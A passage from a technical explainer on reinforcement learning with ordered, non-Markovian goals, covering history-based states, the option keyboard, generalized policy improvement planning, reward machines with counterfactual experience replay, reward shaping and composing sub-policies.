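Abel and Ho also describe a more general result that Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023, which covers agents that remember their whole history. A Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, is the one that ordered goals violate. Under a Markov reward, a step $t$ followed by a future $F$ has the value $r(t) + \gamma V(F)$. For any two futures $F$ and $G$, it follows that

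$$V(t, F) + \gamma V(G) = V(t, G) + \gamma V(F)$$

because both sides equal $r(t) + \gamma V(F) + \gamma V(G)$. The fifth axiom expresses this equality as indifference between two lotteries.

Let $t$ be picking up coffee, $F$ walking to the office and $G$ staying put. If the instruction is "coffee, then office", picking up coffee and then walking to the office is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0. A Markov reward can assign value to the coffee and to the office, but it can't make the value of reaching the office depend on having picked up the coffee.

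### The whole history as the state

One reply is that the state was badly chosen. If the state includes the whole history so far, every reward is a function of the current state, and "entered the office after fetching coffee" is an ordinary feature. This is mathematically correct, but Abel and colleagues consider the reply and still use the states that the environment provides, partly because rewards over whole histories are hard to learn.

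The first problem is the number of histories. The 12 by 9 office grid has only 108 positions, but with four possible moves at each step, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences of 20 moves. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Even in small environments, storing what the agent does after every possible history soon becomes infeasible, so the method collects this information only for the histories that would best narrow down the possible goals.

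The second problem is that states never repeat. Every step makes the history longer, so an agent that returns to the same hallway square is in a new state. An agent with a table of action values normally learns about a square by visiting it many times, but with histories as states, the table has a separate entry for each way of getting there. Using histories as states also defeats the purpose of keeping a library of policies, because the agent would need a separate successor-feature forecast for every history, even though the same policy from the same square leads to the same future positions.

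A neural network could avoid some of this by treating similar histories alike. But learning would then depend on the network's summary of the history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn such a summary and update it at every step. With an ideal summary, the best policy based on the summary alone does as well as the best policy based on the whole history. In one example, an agent balances a pole on a cart and observes only velocities. It can reconstruct the positions by adding up the velocities, and then it no longer needs the old observations.

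### Remembering only what the reward needs

The idea of adding just enough memory to the state is older than successor features. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, point out that a reward for having reached a goal at least once requires only one bit of memory, while a full record of the past would grow without limit. People could already add such bits by hand, but finding a small set that was sufficient took some ingenuity. The paper's algorithm finds such a set automatically.

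The designer writes the reward as a formula about the past, using operators such as "previously", "once" (at some time in the past), "always" and "since". For the coffee task, the formula is "in the office now, and once at the coffee machine". Under this formula, the agent receives a reward at every step it spends in the office after getting coffee. A longer formula can restrict the reward to the first arrival with coffee.

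For each formula, the algorithm then determines what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. If the agent is at the machine, "once at the coffee machine" is true whatever happened before. Anywhere else, it is true only if it was already true one step earlier. So the agent needs to remember only whether it has been to the machine. Each of the 108 squares gets two versions, one for each possibility, which makes 216 states.

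The result is an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem, even among policies that use the whole history. The agent doesn't need a sensor for the added fact, because it can update that fact from the states it observes.

The amount of memory a reward needs depends on its formula. In one of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, the environment has two yes-or-no facts, P and Q, and therefore four states. The agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. When Q is true, the agent has to know whether P was true one step ago and two steps ago, so each state needs four versions. When Q is false, the agent can't earn the reward now, so only the value of P one step ago matters, and each state needs two versions. The total is 12 states, compared with 64 for a full record of the current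 state and the two before it.

Some formulas require far more versions of a state. If the reward depends on whether P was true exactly $n$ steps ago, the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last $n$ steps, which can take $2^n$ versions of a state, or over a million for 20 steps. A reward that depends on whether P was true at some time in the last 20 steps requires far fewer, because the agent only has to count the steps since P was last true. The basic algorithm can also make distinctions that the reward doesn't require, but a further step can merge the unnecessary states.

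Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory from the preferences, without a formula. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step the histories share. The result applies to problems with a fixed final date and assumes that preferences are continuous and consistent over time.

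Even a very small memory makes it harder for the agent to reuse what it has learned. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out that if an agent treats each pair of environment state and memory as a separate state, what it learns about an action in one pair doesn't help in another, even though the environment behaves the same way. An agent that learned where the hallway leads when it had no coffee has to learn it again once it has some.

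## How far does it help to let the weights change from state to state?

Letting the weights change from state to state allows an agent to solve many tasks that no single weighting can express, but only if the state shows how far the task has progressed. The stored policies and their successor features stay fixed, and the agent learns only which weights to use in each state. In the corridor, the cell doesn't show whether the agent has been to A, so changing the weights by cell isn't enough.

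### The option keyboard

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, build on an analogy by Richard Sutton, in which an agent acts on the world through a piano keyboard. Each stored policy is a key, and a weight vector is a chord that sounds several keys at once. A second learned policy, the meta-policy $\omega$, decides which chord to play. In the version that Alegre and colleagues use, it outputs a weight vector $\omega(s)$ in every state, and GPI acts on that vector:

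$$\pi_\omega(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s)$$

If $\omega(s)$ is the same vector $w$ in every state, this is ordinary GPI, or, as Barreto and colleagues put it, one endless chord.

Weights that change from state to state steer the agent but no longer describe what the designer values. The agent learns $\omega$ by ordinary reinforcement learning from the task's reward, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features. GPI still compares the values of taking an action and then following one stored policy under the weights $\omega(s)$, but these values no longer predict the agent's return, because the weights may change at the next step. The agent therefore has to learn by trial which weights lead to good actions. On a linear task the meta-policy can use constant weights, as GPI does, so the best meta-policy does at least as well as GPI.

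Learning $\omega$ is often easier than learning the task from scratch, because the same weights can stay correct for many steps. Alegre and colleagues show this with a simulated car that should drive fast and keep to the rightmost lane. For the first ten steps the weights hardly changed, while the car alternated between accelerating, idling and turning left and right. The car then moved into the right lane under a second stored policy, and ten steps later it returned to the first policy to speed up.

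Changing weights also help when the agent's needs change. In a grid world that Barreto and colleagues designed, an agent has to keep two nutrients within target ranges by collecting three kinds of food. Both levels fall at every step, and the agent may later need to avoid a food it needs now. The agent observes its nutrient levels, and its meta-policy chooses among eight weightings that make it seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient. The two baselines were an agent that could use only the two single-nutrient policies and an agent that learned to choose basic moves directly. Which baseline did better depended on the target ranges, but the keyboard produced useful behaviour even where the single-nutrient policies alone were of little use.

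Combining policies can also produce movements that no single policy produces. In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had three policies for walking in directions 120 degrees apart, and it could combine them to walk in the directions in between. A meta-policy with more directions to choose from took longer to learn but performed better in the end.

### Choosing the policies to store

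The keyboard can take an action only if some weighting gives that action the highest score. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among four actions, which lead to the feature totals (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The last total is the average of the other three, so its score is always the average of their scores. Unless all the weights are 0, one of the other three scores higher. If the task's reward makes (1, 1) the best outcome, no meta-policy can reach it. A larger library wouldn't help, because the episode ends after one action. Alegre and colleagues use a four-action example of this kind to prove that there are tasks no keyboard can solve.

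In longer tasks, the choice of stored policies matters a great deal. Earlier work on the keyboard left that choice to the designer. The Option Keyboard Basis, which Alegre and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes it automatically for linear tasks:

1. The agent trains a first policy, for instance for the task that weights all features equally.
2. It trains the meta-policy, which now also receives the weights $w$ of the task as an input. As in the 2022 method for building a convex coverage set, it trains at the weightings where the best available policy changes. The difference is that the available policies now include everything the keyboard has learned to produce.
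3. It collects these weightings for the stored policies and for the keyboard's policies, and tests whether the keyboard can express an optimal policy for each.
4. If every weighting passes, the agent stops. Otherwise it trains a new policy for one that failed, adds it to the library, discards any policy that has become redundant, and returns to step 2.

The test in step 3 uses the advantage of an action. Let $V^\omega(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows the keyboard. Then

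$$A^\omega(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\omega(s')\,\big] - V^\omega(s)$$

A positive advantage means the agent would do better by taking $a$ once and then returning to the keyboard than by following the keyboard throughout. If any weights made GPI choose $a$ in that state, a fully trained meta-policy would already use them, or others at least as good. So if the advantage is still positive after training, the current library cannot produce $a$ there, and the agent needs another policy. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, the keyboard's policy is optimal.

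In practice, the agent estimates the advantages on transitions recorded while training the stored policies. It averages the positive ones for each candidate task and trains next on the task with the highest average. Real training never fully converges, so a positive estimate can also come from an undertrained meta-policy or inaccurate values. The agent may then add a policy it didn't need.

Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every linear task, and that its library never contains more policies than a convex coverage set. The proof assumes that each new policy is optimal for its task and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever the library allows one. The library is often smaller than a convex coverage set because the agent can solve a task that lies between two others by switching between their policies, without storing a third. Switching doesn't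 make the library smaller if every weighting requires a separate route, as in an environment made of unconnected corridors.

The keyboard also tolerates errors in the stored values better than GPI does. These errors don't reduce its performance as long as some weights still rank the best action first, because the agent learns the weights from the rewards it receives.

In the experiments, the new method and the 2022 method had the same number of interactions with the environment per round, but the new method had to use half of them for its meta-policy. In Minecart, where a cart collects two ores while saving fuel, the new method came close to optimal with only two or three stored policies. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, its lead over the 2022 method grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

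### An order that the agent can see

The same library can also solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that the keyboard can represent an optimal policy for a new task if, in every state, the best action for that task is also the best action for some linear task, which may differ from state to state. For every linear task, the keyboard already has weights that produce the best action in a given state, so the new meta-policy only has to choose the right weights in each state. The agent still has to learn this meta-policy.

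Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, tried a task like this with a simpler library, a set of independent policies (SIP). The agent trains one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. For example, one policy might collect red items and avoid green ones, while another does the reverse. If nothing in the environment is random and the agent can obtain each feature without the others, GPI over these policies earns the highest possible total reward under any fixed weighting. The total is undiscounted, so the agent may take longer than it needs to.

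In one experiment, an agent on a 10 by 10 grid with five items of two types had to collect all items of one type before the other. The meta-policy chose among five weight vectors. Over ten runs, the independent policies learned faster and ended with more reward than a library of two policies, each of which collected one type and ignored the other. This is probably because an agent that ignores green items sometimes walks over one on its way to a red one, which breaks the order. The independent policies also matched the final performance of DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, which learned the task from basic moves.

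Alegre and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five items of each type, in random positions in every episode. The grid wraps around at the edges, and the two features record whether the agent has just collected an item of each type. The agent sees an image of the grid with one layer for each type. They ran each method with 15 random seeds:

| Method | Prior learning | Result on the ordered task |
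|---|---|---|
| Option Keyboard Basis | Library from linear tasks | Solved it, fastest |
| SIP | One policy per item type | Solved it, more slowly |
| DQN | None | Did not solve it |
| GPI with fixed weights | Policies for one type only, or for both equally | Constant reference levels |

The learning curves give an incomplete comparison with DQN because they count the interactions used to train the meta-policies but not those used to build the libraries, which had a budget of 50,000 per round. DQN also learned the task in the earlier experiment, so its failure here doesn't show that it can't learn the task.

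The keyboard works in this experiment because the image shows which items are left. The agent should collect red items and avoid green ones while any red remain, then collect green. The right weights therefore depend only on the current image. If the reward for each item depends only on what is left when the agent picks it up, the reward is Markovian too. Adding a third feature, "picked up a green item when no red ones were left", would make the reward a weighted sum of the features. The task is therefore like the one with boxes and triangles, where the features were too coarse but the state held all the necessary information.

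The agent would need memory under a stricter rule, where taking a single green item too early spoils the whole episode. Once the red items are gone and three green ones remain, the image doesn't show whether the agent took the other two too early.

### Back in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, a meta-policy whose only input is the current cell outputs the same weights on both visits to cell 3, so GPI picks the same move both times, although the agent should go left on the first visit and right on the second. Choosing the weights at random doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting policy is still memoryless. The theorem about non-linear tasks doesn't apply either, because the best move in cell 3 depends on which visit it is, not just on the cell.

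The designer could let the weights in the reward itself change with the state, so that the reward is $\phi(s,a,s') \cdot w(s)$. Alegre and colleagues show that if the features are never all zero, this form can express every reward that depends on the state alone. But it is still a Markov reward, so the reward for B cannot depend on an earlier visit to A.

One bit of memory is enough if the meta-policy can read it. Let $m$ be 0 before the agent has visited A and 1 afterwards, and let the library contain one policy that heads for A and one that heads for B:

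| Cell | Memory $m$ | Weights $\omega(s,m)$ on A and B | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | (1, 0) | left |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 1) | right |

The stored policies don't need this bit. The states they lead to depend only on the agent's current cell, so the same successor features work before and after the visit to A. Only the choice of weights depends on the bit. Some mechanism still has to set the bit when the agent enters A.

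The original keyboard has a little memory because its meta-policy doesn't choose new weights at every step. Barreto and colleagues add a "stop" action, and the agent keeps the same weights until GPI values stopping above every ordinary move. A chord is therefore an option, a sub-policy with a rule for when it stops. If chords stop only at A or B, the agent chooses "head for A" in cell 3 and "head for B" on arriving in cell 1. When it passes through cell 3 again, the second chord is still active, so it doesn't choose a new one. This memory lasts only as long as the chord. If the task is to visit A twice and then B, the agent has to choose differently on its two arrivals at A, and with these two chords it fails again.

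Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, hold each chord for a fixed number of steps. Their agent learns its features from data without rewards. These features vary smoothly across the environment, so a small number of them cannot represent a reward that changes sharply between neighbouring states. In a four-room example, the best policy for a five-feature approximation of the reward never reached the goal, but three chords of six steps each gave a nearly optimal route.

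With fixed lengths, success in the corridor depends on where the chords end. If they last three moves, the first takes the agent from cell 3 to A and back to cell 2, where it can choose B. It then reaches B after six moves, the fewest possible. If they last two moves, the agent leaves A, has to choose again in cell 3, and returns to A, repeating this loop forever.

### Switching at random times

A different approach keeps the weights fixed and plans ahead with sequences of stored policies. In the plans that Thakoor and colleagues evaluate, the agent follows one policy and after each step switches to the next with probability $\alpha$. For each stored policy, the agent learns two models that sample where it will be at a random future time. One has a shorter horizon, for when the policy comes first in a plan, and the other has the full horizon, for when it comes last. To evaluate a plan with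 two policies, the agent samples a state $S_1$ from the first policy's short-horizon model and then, starting at $S_1$, a state $S_2$ from the second policy's full-horizon model. If $r(s)$ is the reward for entering state $s$, the value of the plan is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta}\, r(S_1) + \frac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}\, r(S_2)\Big], \qquad \beta = \gamma(1-\alpha)$$

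The short-horizon models use a discount factor $\beta$, which is smaller than the full-horizon models' $\gamma$ because the first policy can end through a switch as well as through discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1/9$, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the two rewards count equally.

With four stored policies, eight models are enough to evaluate all 16 two-policy plans without further learning. GPI over the plans is at least as good as every plan in the set, provided the set also contains what remains of each plan after a switch. For example, a set that contains "head for A, then for B" must also contain "head for B".

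Thakoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach randomly placed targets using four policies, one for each direction. Ordinary GPI succeeded in about half of the episodes, while GPI over two-policy plans succeeded in nearly all of them. Many targets require a change of direction, which ordinary GPI does not account for when it compares actions.

In the corridor, an agent could carry out such a plan instead of only using it to compare actions. If it heads for A and switches to B with $\alpha = 0.01$, it gets the order wrong only when it switches after the first move, which happens once in a hundred runs. The whole trip takes just over 100 moves on average, compared with at least 400 from A to B alone for a memoryless agent with the same error rate. Remembering which policy is running helps even when the switch is random, but GPI discards this memory because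 it compares all the plans afresh in every state.

In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) let each policy in a plan have its own switching probability. Ordinary GPI is the special case in which the agent takes one action and then follows a single policy forever. They tested the method on a simulated ant in mazes and on a robot arm that moves cubes. On the long tasks, it improved on GPI by 89% on average and did about three times as well as planning one action at a time. With four cubes, one family of policies never succeeded by itself but succeeded in 76% of attempts with planning.

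Farebrother and colleagues leave state-dependent switching probabilities to future work. In the corridor, a plan that always switches at A and never before would reach B in exactly six moves, provided the agent doesn't choose a new plan on the way. However, their planner looks for the plan with the highest reward, and the reward depends only on the state, so a reward for being at B favours going there directly.

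## How does a reward machine turn an ordered goal into an ordinary reward?

A reward machine tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached, and it can give a different reward in each stage. If the agent treats the stage as part of its state, the reward again depends only on the current step, and standard learning algorithms work. In the corridor, the reward machine supplies the missing bit of memory, and "first A, then B" becomes a fixed weight vector. But the successor features the agent learns this way are useful only for goals with the same stages.

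### Stages and events

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argued that there is little reason to hide the reward's structure from the agent, since a designer usually has to program the reward anyway.

The designer first chooses a set of events, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office". A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ returns which of these events are true on each transition. In the 2018 version, the function depended only on the state the agent arrives in. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defines it over the whole transition, so it can also detect events such as a movement.

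Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by five parts:

- a finite set $U$ of stages
- a starting stage $u_0$
- a set $F$ of final stages, which end the task (a task that never ends has none)
- a rule $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ that gives the next stage when the events $\sigma$ occur in stage $u$
- a rule $\delta_r(u)$ that gives the reward function for stage $u$

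Each stage has its own Markov reward. In a "simple" reward machine, this reward is a number $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ that depends on the stage $u$ and the events $\sigma$. A reward machine with only one stage is an ordinary Markov reward. Adding stages lets it express loops, alternatives and prohibitions, although a finite set of stages cannot count events without limit.

Their main example is an office whose floor has fragile decorations. The agent has to get coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on a decoration:

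| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | decoration | Failed (end) | 0 |
| No coffee | office, or nothing | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| Has coffee | decoration | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Has coffee | coffee, or nothing | Has coffee | 0 |

The agent from the earlier office example starts next to the coffee machine. Its first step left triggers "coffee", and the stage changes from "no coffee" to "has coffee". The step back and the first step down trigger nothing. The second step down triggers "office", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down, it makes the same last move into the same square, but the stage is still "no coffee", so the reward is 0. If it fetches the coffee and then breaks a decoration on the way, the task ends without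 a reward.

### The product MDP

The agent can now learn in the product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$ of an environment state and a stage. Taking action $a$ leads to the pair $(s',u')$ with probability

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The environment changes state as before, and the resulting events determine the next stage. The reward for the step is $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$, which is Markov because it depends only on the current state and stage, the action and the next state. With two unfinished stages, the office has 216 states, as it does with Bacchus and colleagues' formula.

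A policy has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original task. The agent can therefore use any algorithm for ordinary MDPs, and the algorithm's guarantees still hold. For example, tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of state and stage. The agent only has to track its current stage, which it can do using the labelling function and the reward machine.

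### The corridor with stages

For "first A, then B" in the five-cell corridor, stage 1 lasts until the agent enters A, and stage 2 lasts from then until it enters B. The stage is the one bit of memory that the meta-policy needed, so the agent can go left in $(3,1)$ and right in $(3,2)$.

The goal can again be written as a weighting of features. The original features were "entered A" and "entered B". Pairing each with each of the two stages gives four features, and "first A, then B" has a weight of 1 on "entered B in stage 2" and 0 on the other three.

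The table shows the discounted totals for three ways of behaving from cell 3, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The last row is for the memoryless twin, the policy that had the same successor features as the correct plan. As before, its runs end when it enters B.

| Behaviour | A, stage 1 | B, stage 1 | A, stage 2 | B, stage 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| B, then A, then stop | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
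| Memoryless twin | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The twin's totals for A still add up to 0.90 and its totals for B to 0.59, as in the plan. But most of its visits to B come too early, and the new features count those separately.

The same four weights also work in a corridor of any length, whereas the earlier weights on A and B had to change with the distances. If the door to A is locked, the agent gains nothing by going to B instead. If the only way to A leads through B, the agent has to return to B after reaching A to get its reward. Likewise, a designer who wants an agent to ask before it deletes a file can put the positive weight on "deleted the file after asking".

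With the stages fixed, the agent can use successor features for other goals as usual. For example, the weights $(0,-1,0,1)$ add a penalty for entering B too early, and the agent can evaluate its stored policies under them without learning anything new.

### Forecasts that belong to one reward machine

This doesn't help with a goal that has different stages. For "first B, then A", stage 2 has to begin when the agent enters B. The agent's existing forecast for "entered A in stage 2" is based on stage 2 beginning at A, so the agent can't use it for the new goal. It has to learn new successor features for the new product MDP, even though the corridor and the routes to A and B haven't changed.

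A larger reward machine can cover both orders if it has a separate stage for each set of places the agent has visited: none, A only, B only, or both. With $N$ places, that is $2^N$ stages. Camacho and colleagues describe a general way to merge several goals into one reward machine, but the merged machine can have as many stages as the product of the separate goals' stage counts. Ten goals with three stages each could require $3^{10}$, or 59,049, stages. The designer also has to know all the goals in advance.

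Even with the right weights, GPI may not find the plan. If the library contains only "head for A" and "head for B", every entry in the GPI table for cell 3 at stage 1 is 0, because no single move followed by one of these policies visits A and then B. The same problem arose in the key and door example, and adding the stage to the state doesn't remove it.

### Learning about every stage from one step

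The product MDP also makes the agent relearn the same facts about its environment in each stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid much of this repetition with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After the agent takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, it computes the reward and next stage that the same step would have produced in each of the other stages. For stage $v$, these are $\delta_r(v)(s,a,s')$ and $\delta_u(v, L(s,a,s'))$. The agent then learns from one experience per stage, as if all of them were real. This requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

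For example, suppose the agent has never visited A and moves right from cell 4 into B during stage 1. This step earns no reward, but in stage 2 it would have earned a reward of 1 and finished the task. With a learning rate of 0.5 and initial values of 0, the agent raises its value for moving right in state $(4,2)$ to 0.5. The next time it moves from cell 3 to cell 4, it raises the value of that move in stage 2 to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The agent therefore starts learning how to reach B in stage 2 before it has ever visited A.

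Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often, the same condition that ordinary Q-learning requires. The usual proof applies because the stage doesn't affect how the environment changes, so each imagined experience has the same probability as if the agent had really been in that stage.

Their 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but stores a separate value function for each stage. With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. They differ when neural networks estimate the values, because QRM needs one network per stage while CRM needs only one that takes the stage as an input. QRM can also learn several tasks at once. The 2018 example had three tasks, which were delivering coffee, patrolling four places, and delivering coffee with mail, and they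 had 13 stages in total. An agent that passed the office while patrolling used that one step to update all 13 value functions.

CRM can go wrong when completing part of a task changes the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that collects boxes, which disappear when it picks them up. If the agent later crosses a cell it has emptied, it learns from CRM that the cell has nothing to collect, even in the stage before it collected the box. Recording the remaining boxes in the environment state would prevent this error, but the experience would then describe a combination that cannot occur, and the agent would learn nothing useful from it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) covers automata whose state affects how the environment changes. In that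 setting, the agent can share a step only among automaton states with the same transition probabilities.

### Extra rewards along the way

Even with CRM, the agent may explore for a long time before it gets any reward. Camacho and colleagues therefore use the reward machine to generate intermediate rewards. They rely on a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, the designer can add

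$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

to every reward without changing which policies are optimal. This is called potential-based reward shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential.

To find a potential, they ignore the environment and pretend that the agent can trigger any event it likes at each step. Value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal values, then gives each stage a value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "has coffee" is worth 1, because the delivery is one event away, and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The final stages are worth 0. The potential is minus the value of the stage, which gives these extra rewards:

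| Step | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Move around without coffee | $0.9 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ |
| Pick up the coffee | $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.9 = 0$ |
| Move around with coffee | $0.9 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.1$ |
| Deliver the coffee | $0 + 1 = 1$ |
| Break a decoration without coffee | $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ |
| Break a decoration with coffee | $0 + 1 = 1$ |

It may look odd that the agent earns something for breaking a decoration. But when one adds up the discounted extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

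$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

If the run ends in a final stage, the first term on the right is 0 and the total is 0.9. An agent that immediately breaks a decoration gets the 0.9 in one step, while one that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, which adds up to the same total. Only an agent that delivers the coffee also gets the original reward. The extra rewards can therefore change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best.

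In Camacho and colleagues' experiments, shaping clearly sped up QRM in two gridworlds but made no difference in a task with continuous states. Toro Icarte and colleagues later found that shaping helped both CRM and plain Q-learning in gridworlds but made every method worse when the agent learned ten continuous-state tasks together. Shaping works only for simple reward machines, because it ignores rewards that depend on the environment state.

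### The experiments of 2020

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with the same learning algorithm applied directly to the product MDP. They used Q-learning in the gridworlds and a variant of DQN in Water World, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order. For a simulated cheetah-like robot, they used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs | Result with CRM |
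|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 4 together | 60 | Quickly learned to solve all four optimally, far ahead of Q-learning |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 together | 6 on each of 10 maps | Much larger lead over Q-learning |
| Water World | 10 together | 2 on each of 10 maps | Best final policies |
| Robot, back and forth | 1 | 20 | 9 laps on average |
| Robot, one distant point | 1 | 20 | Reached the point in some runs, unreliably |

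In the back-and-forth task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and had 1,000 steps per episode. DDPG alone did no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took over three days. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before it reached each point so it could turn round quickly. A hierarchical method, which learned a separate sub-policy for each change of stage, completed only about 6 laps because it ran at full speed until it reached each point.

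The other robot task gave a reward only at the last of a chain of points. CRM helped little because the robot rarely made a step that would have earned this reward in any stage. In the back-and-forth task, by contrast, reaching one point while heading for the other was useful experience. The hierarchical method did best on the chain, reaching the end in under 90 steps. *Do It for HER* (2026) addresses such rare rewards by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from failed runs by treating an outcome it reached as the goal.

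CRM reduces the number of steps the agent must take in its environment, but each step requires more computation. When all tasks were learned together, CRM raised the average running time from 2.9 to 32 seconds in the office and from 1.3 to 49 minutes in the Minecraft-like grid. Its advantage over Q-learning was smaller when the agent learned only the hardest office task. Alechina and Logan likewise advise in their teaching slides, *Lecture 2*, that standard algorithms on the product MDP are often enough for simple tasks, while CRM is useful when there are many sub-tasks.

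### Faster methods since then

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* introduces QR-Max, an algorithm that shares a whole model of the environment between stages, whereas CRM shares single steps. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each square, whatever the stage. After 39 tries, it treats its estimated probabilities for that action's outcomes as known in every stage. It learns the changes of stage separately and needs to observe each one only once, because they involve no chance. Until it knows what an action does, it assumes the best possible outcome, which makes it explore.

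*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* reports how many steps each method needed to match an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs. R-Max is the older algorithm that learns a separate model for each stage:

| Method | Office with walls and obstacles | Maze with two coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QRM | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
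| QR-Max | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max, given the reward machine | 3,125 | 5,630 |

In the maze, coffee from the nearer machine earned a reward of 1 and coffee from the farther machine earned 1,000. QRM spent millions of steps on the nearer machine. The comparison covers small environments with discrete actions, where the agent can keep a table of counts. The paper also has a version that groups continuous states into buckets.

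There is theoretical support for this kind of sharing. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, study regret, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. For a standard algorithm that ignores the structure of the product MDP, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of stages times the number of environment states. For one version of their own algorithm, it grows with

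$$\sqrt{Q^2E + O^2A}$$

where $Q$ is the number of stages, $O$ the number of environment states, $A$ the number of actions and $E$ the largest number of relevant event combinations in any stage. If there are far more environment states than stages, the second term dominates, and the bound is smaller than the standard one by a factor of about $Q$. These are upper bounds, so the actual saving may be different.

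*About Time* (2025) extends CRM to tasks with time limits. Its reward machine has clocks as well as stages, and the agent imagines each step with different clock readings and delays. This increased returns and shortened episodes on a taxi task and on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid.

When sub-tasks can come in any order, an ordinary reward machine may need too many stages to be practical. With eight boxes to collect, it needs one for each of the 256 possible sets of collected boxes, and CRM creates an experience for every stage it can use. In Levina and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes, while their own method found an optimal policy for eight boxes. It learns one value function per sub-task instead of one per stage, and it chooses the order from estimates of how many steps remain. The method can also reduce the number of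 policies to learn when the order is fixed. For "A, then B, then A again", the agent learns one policy for reaching A and uses it twice, whereas QRM learns a separate policy for each of the three stages.

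## Can an ordered task be assembled from separately learned sub-policies?

An agent can complete an ordered task with sub-policies it learned separately, such as "get coffee" and "go to the office", if a high-level policy chooses which to run next. It can then perform the same sub-tasks in a new order without relearning any of them. The main weakness is that the quickest way to finish one sub-task may leave the agent badly placed for the next.

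### Adding a constant to a known solution

In *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, Singh (1992) worked out when an agent can reuse the solution to a single task as part of a sequence. In an elemental task, the agent must bring the environment to a particular final state. A composite task is an ordered list of elemental tasks. Singh adds one bit to the state for each elemental task to record whether the agent has completed it.

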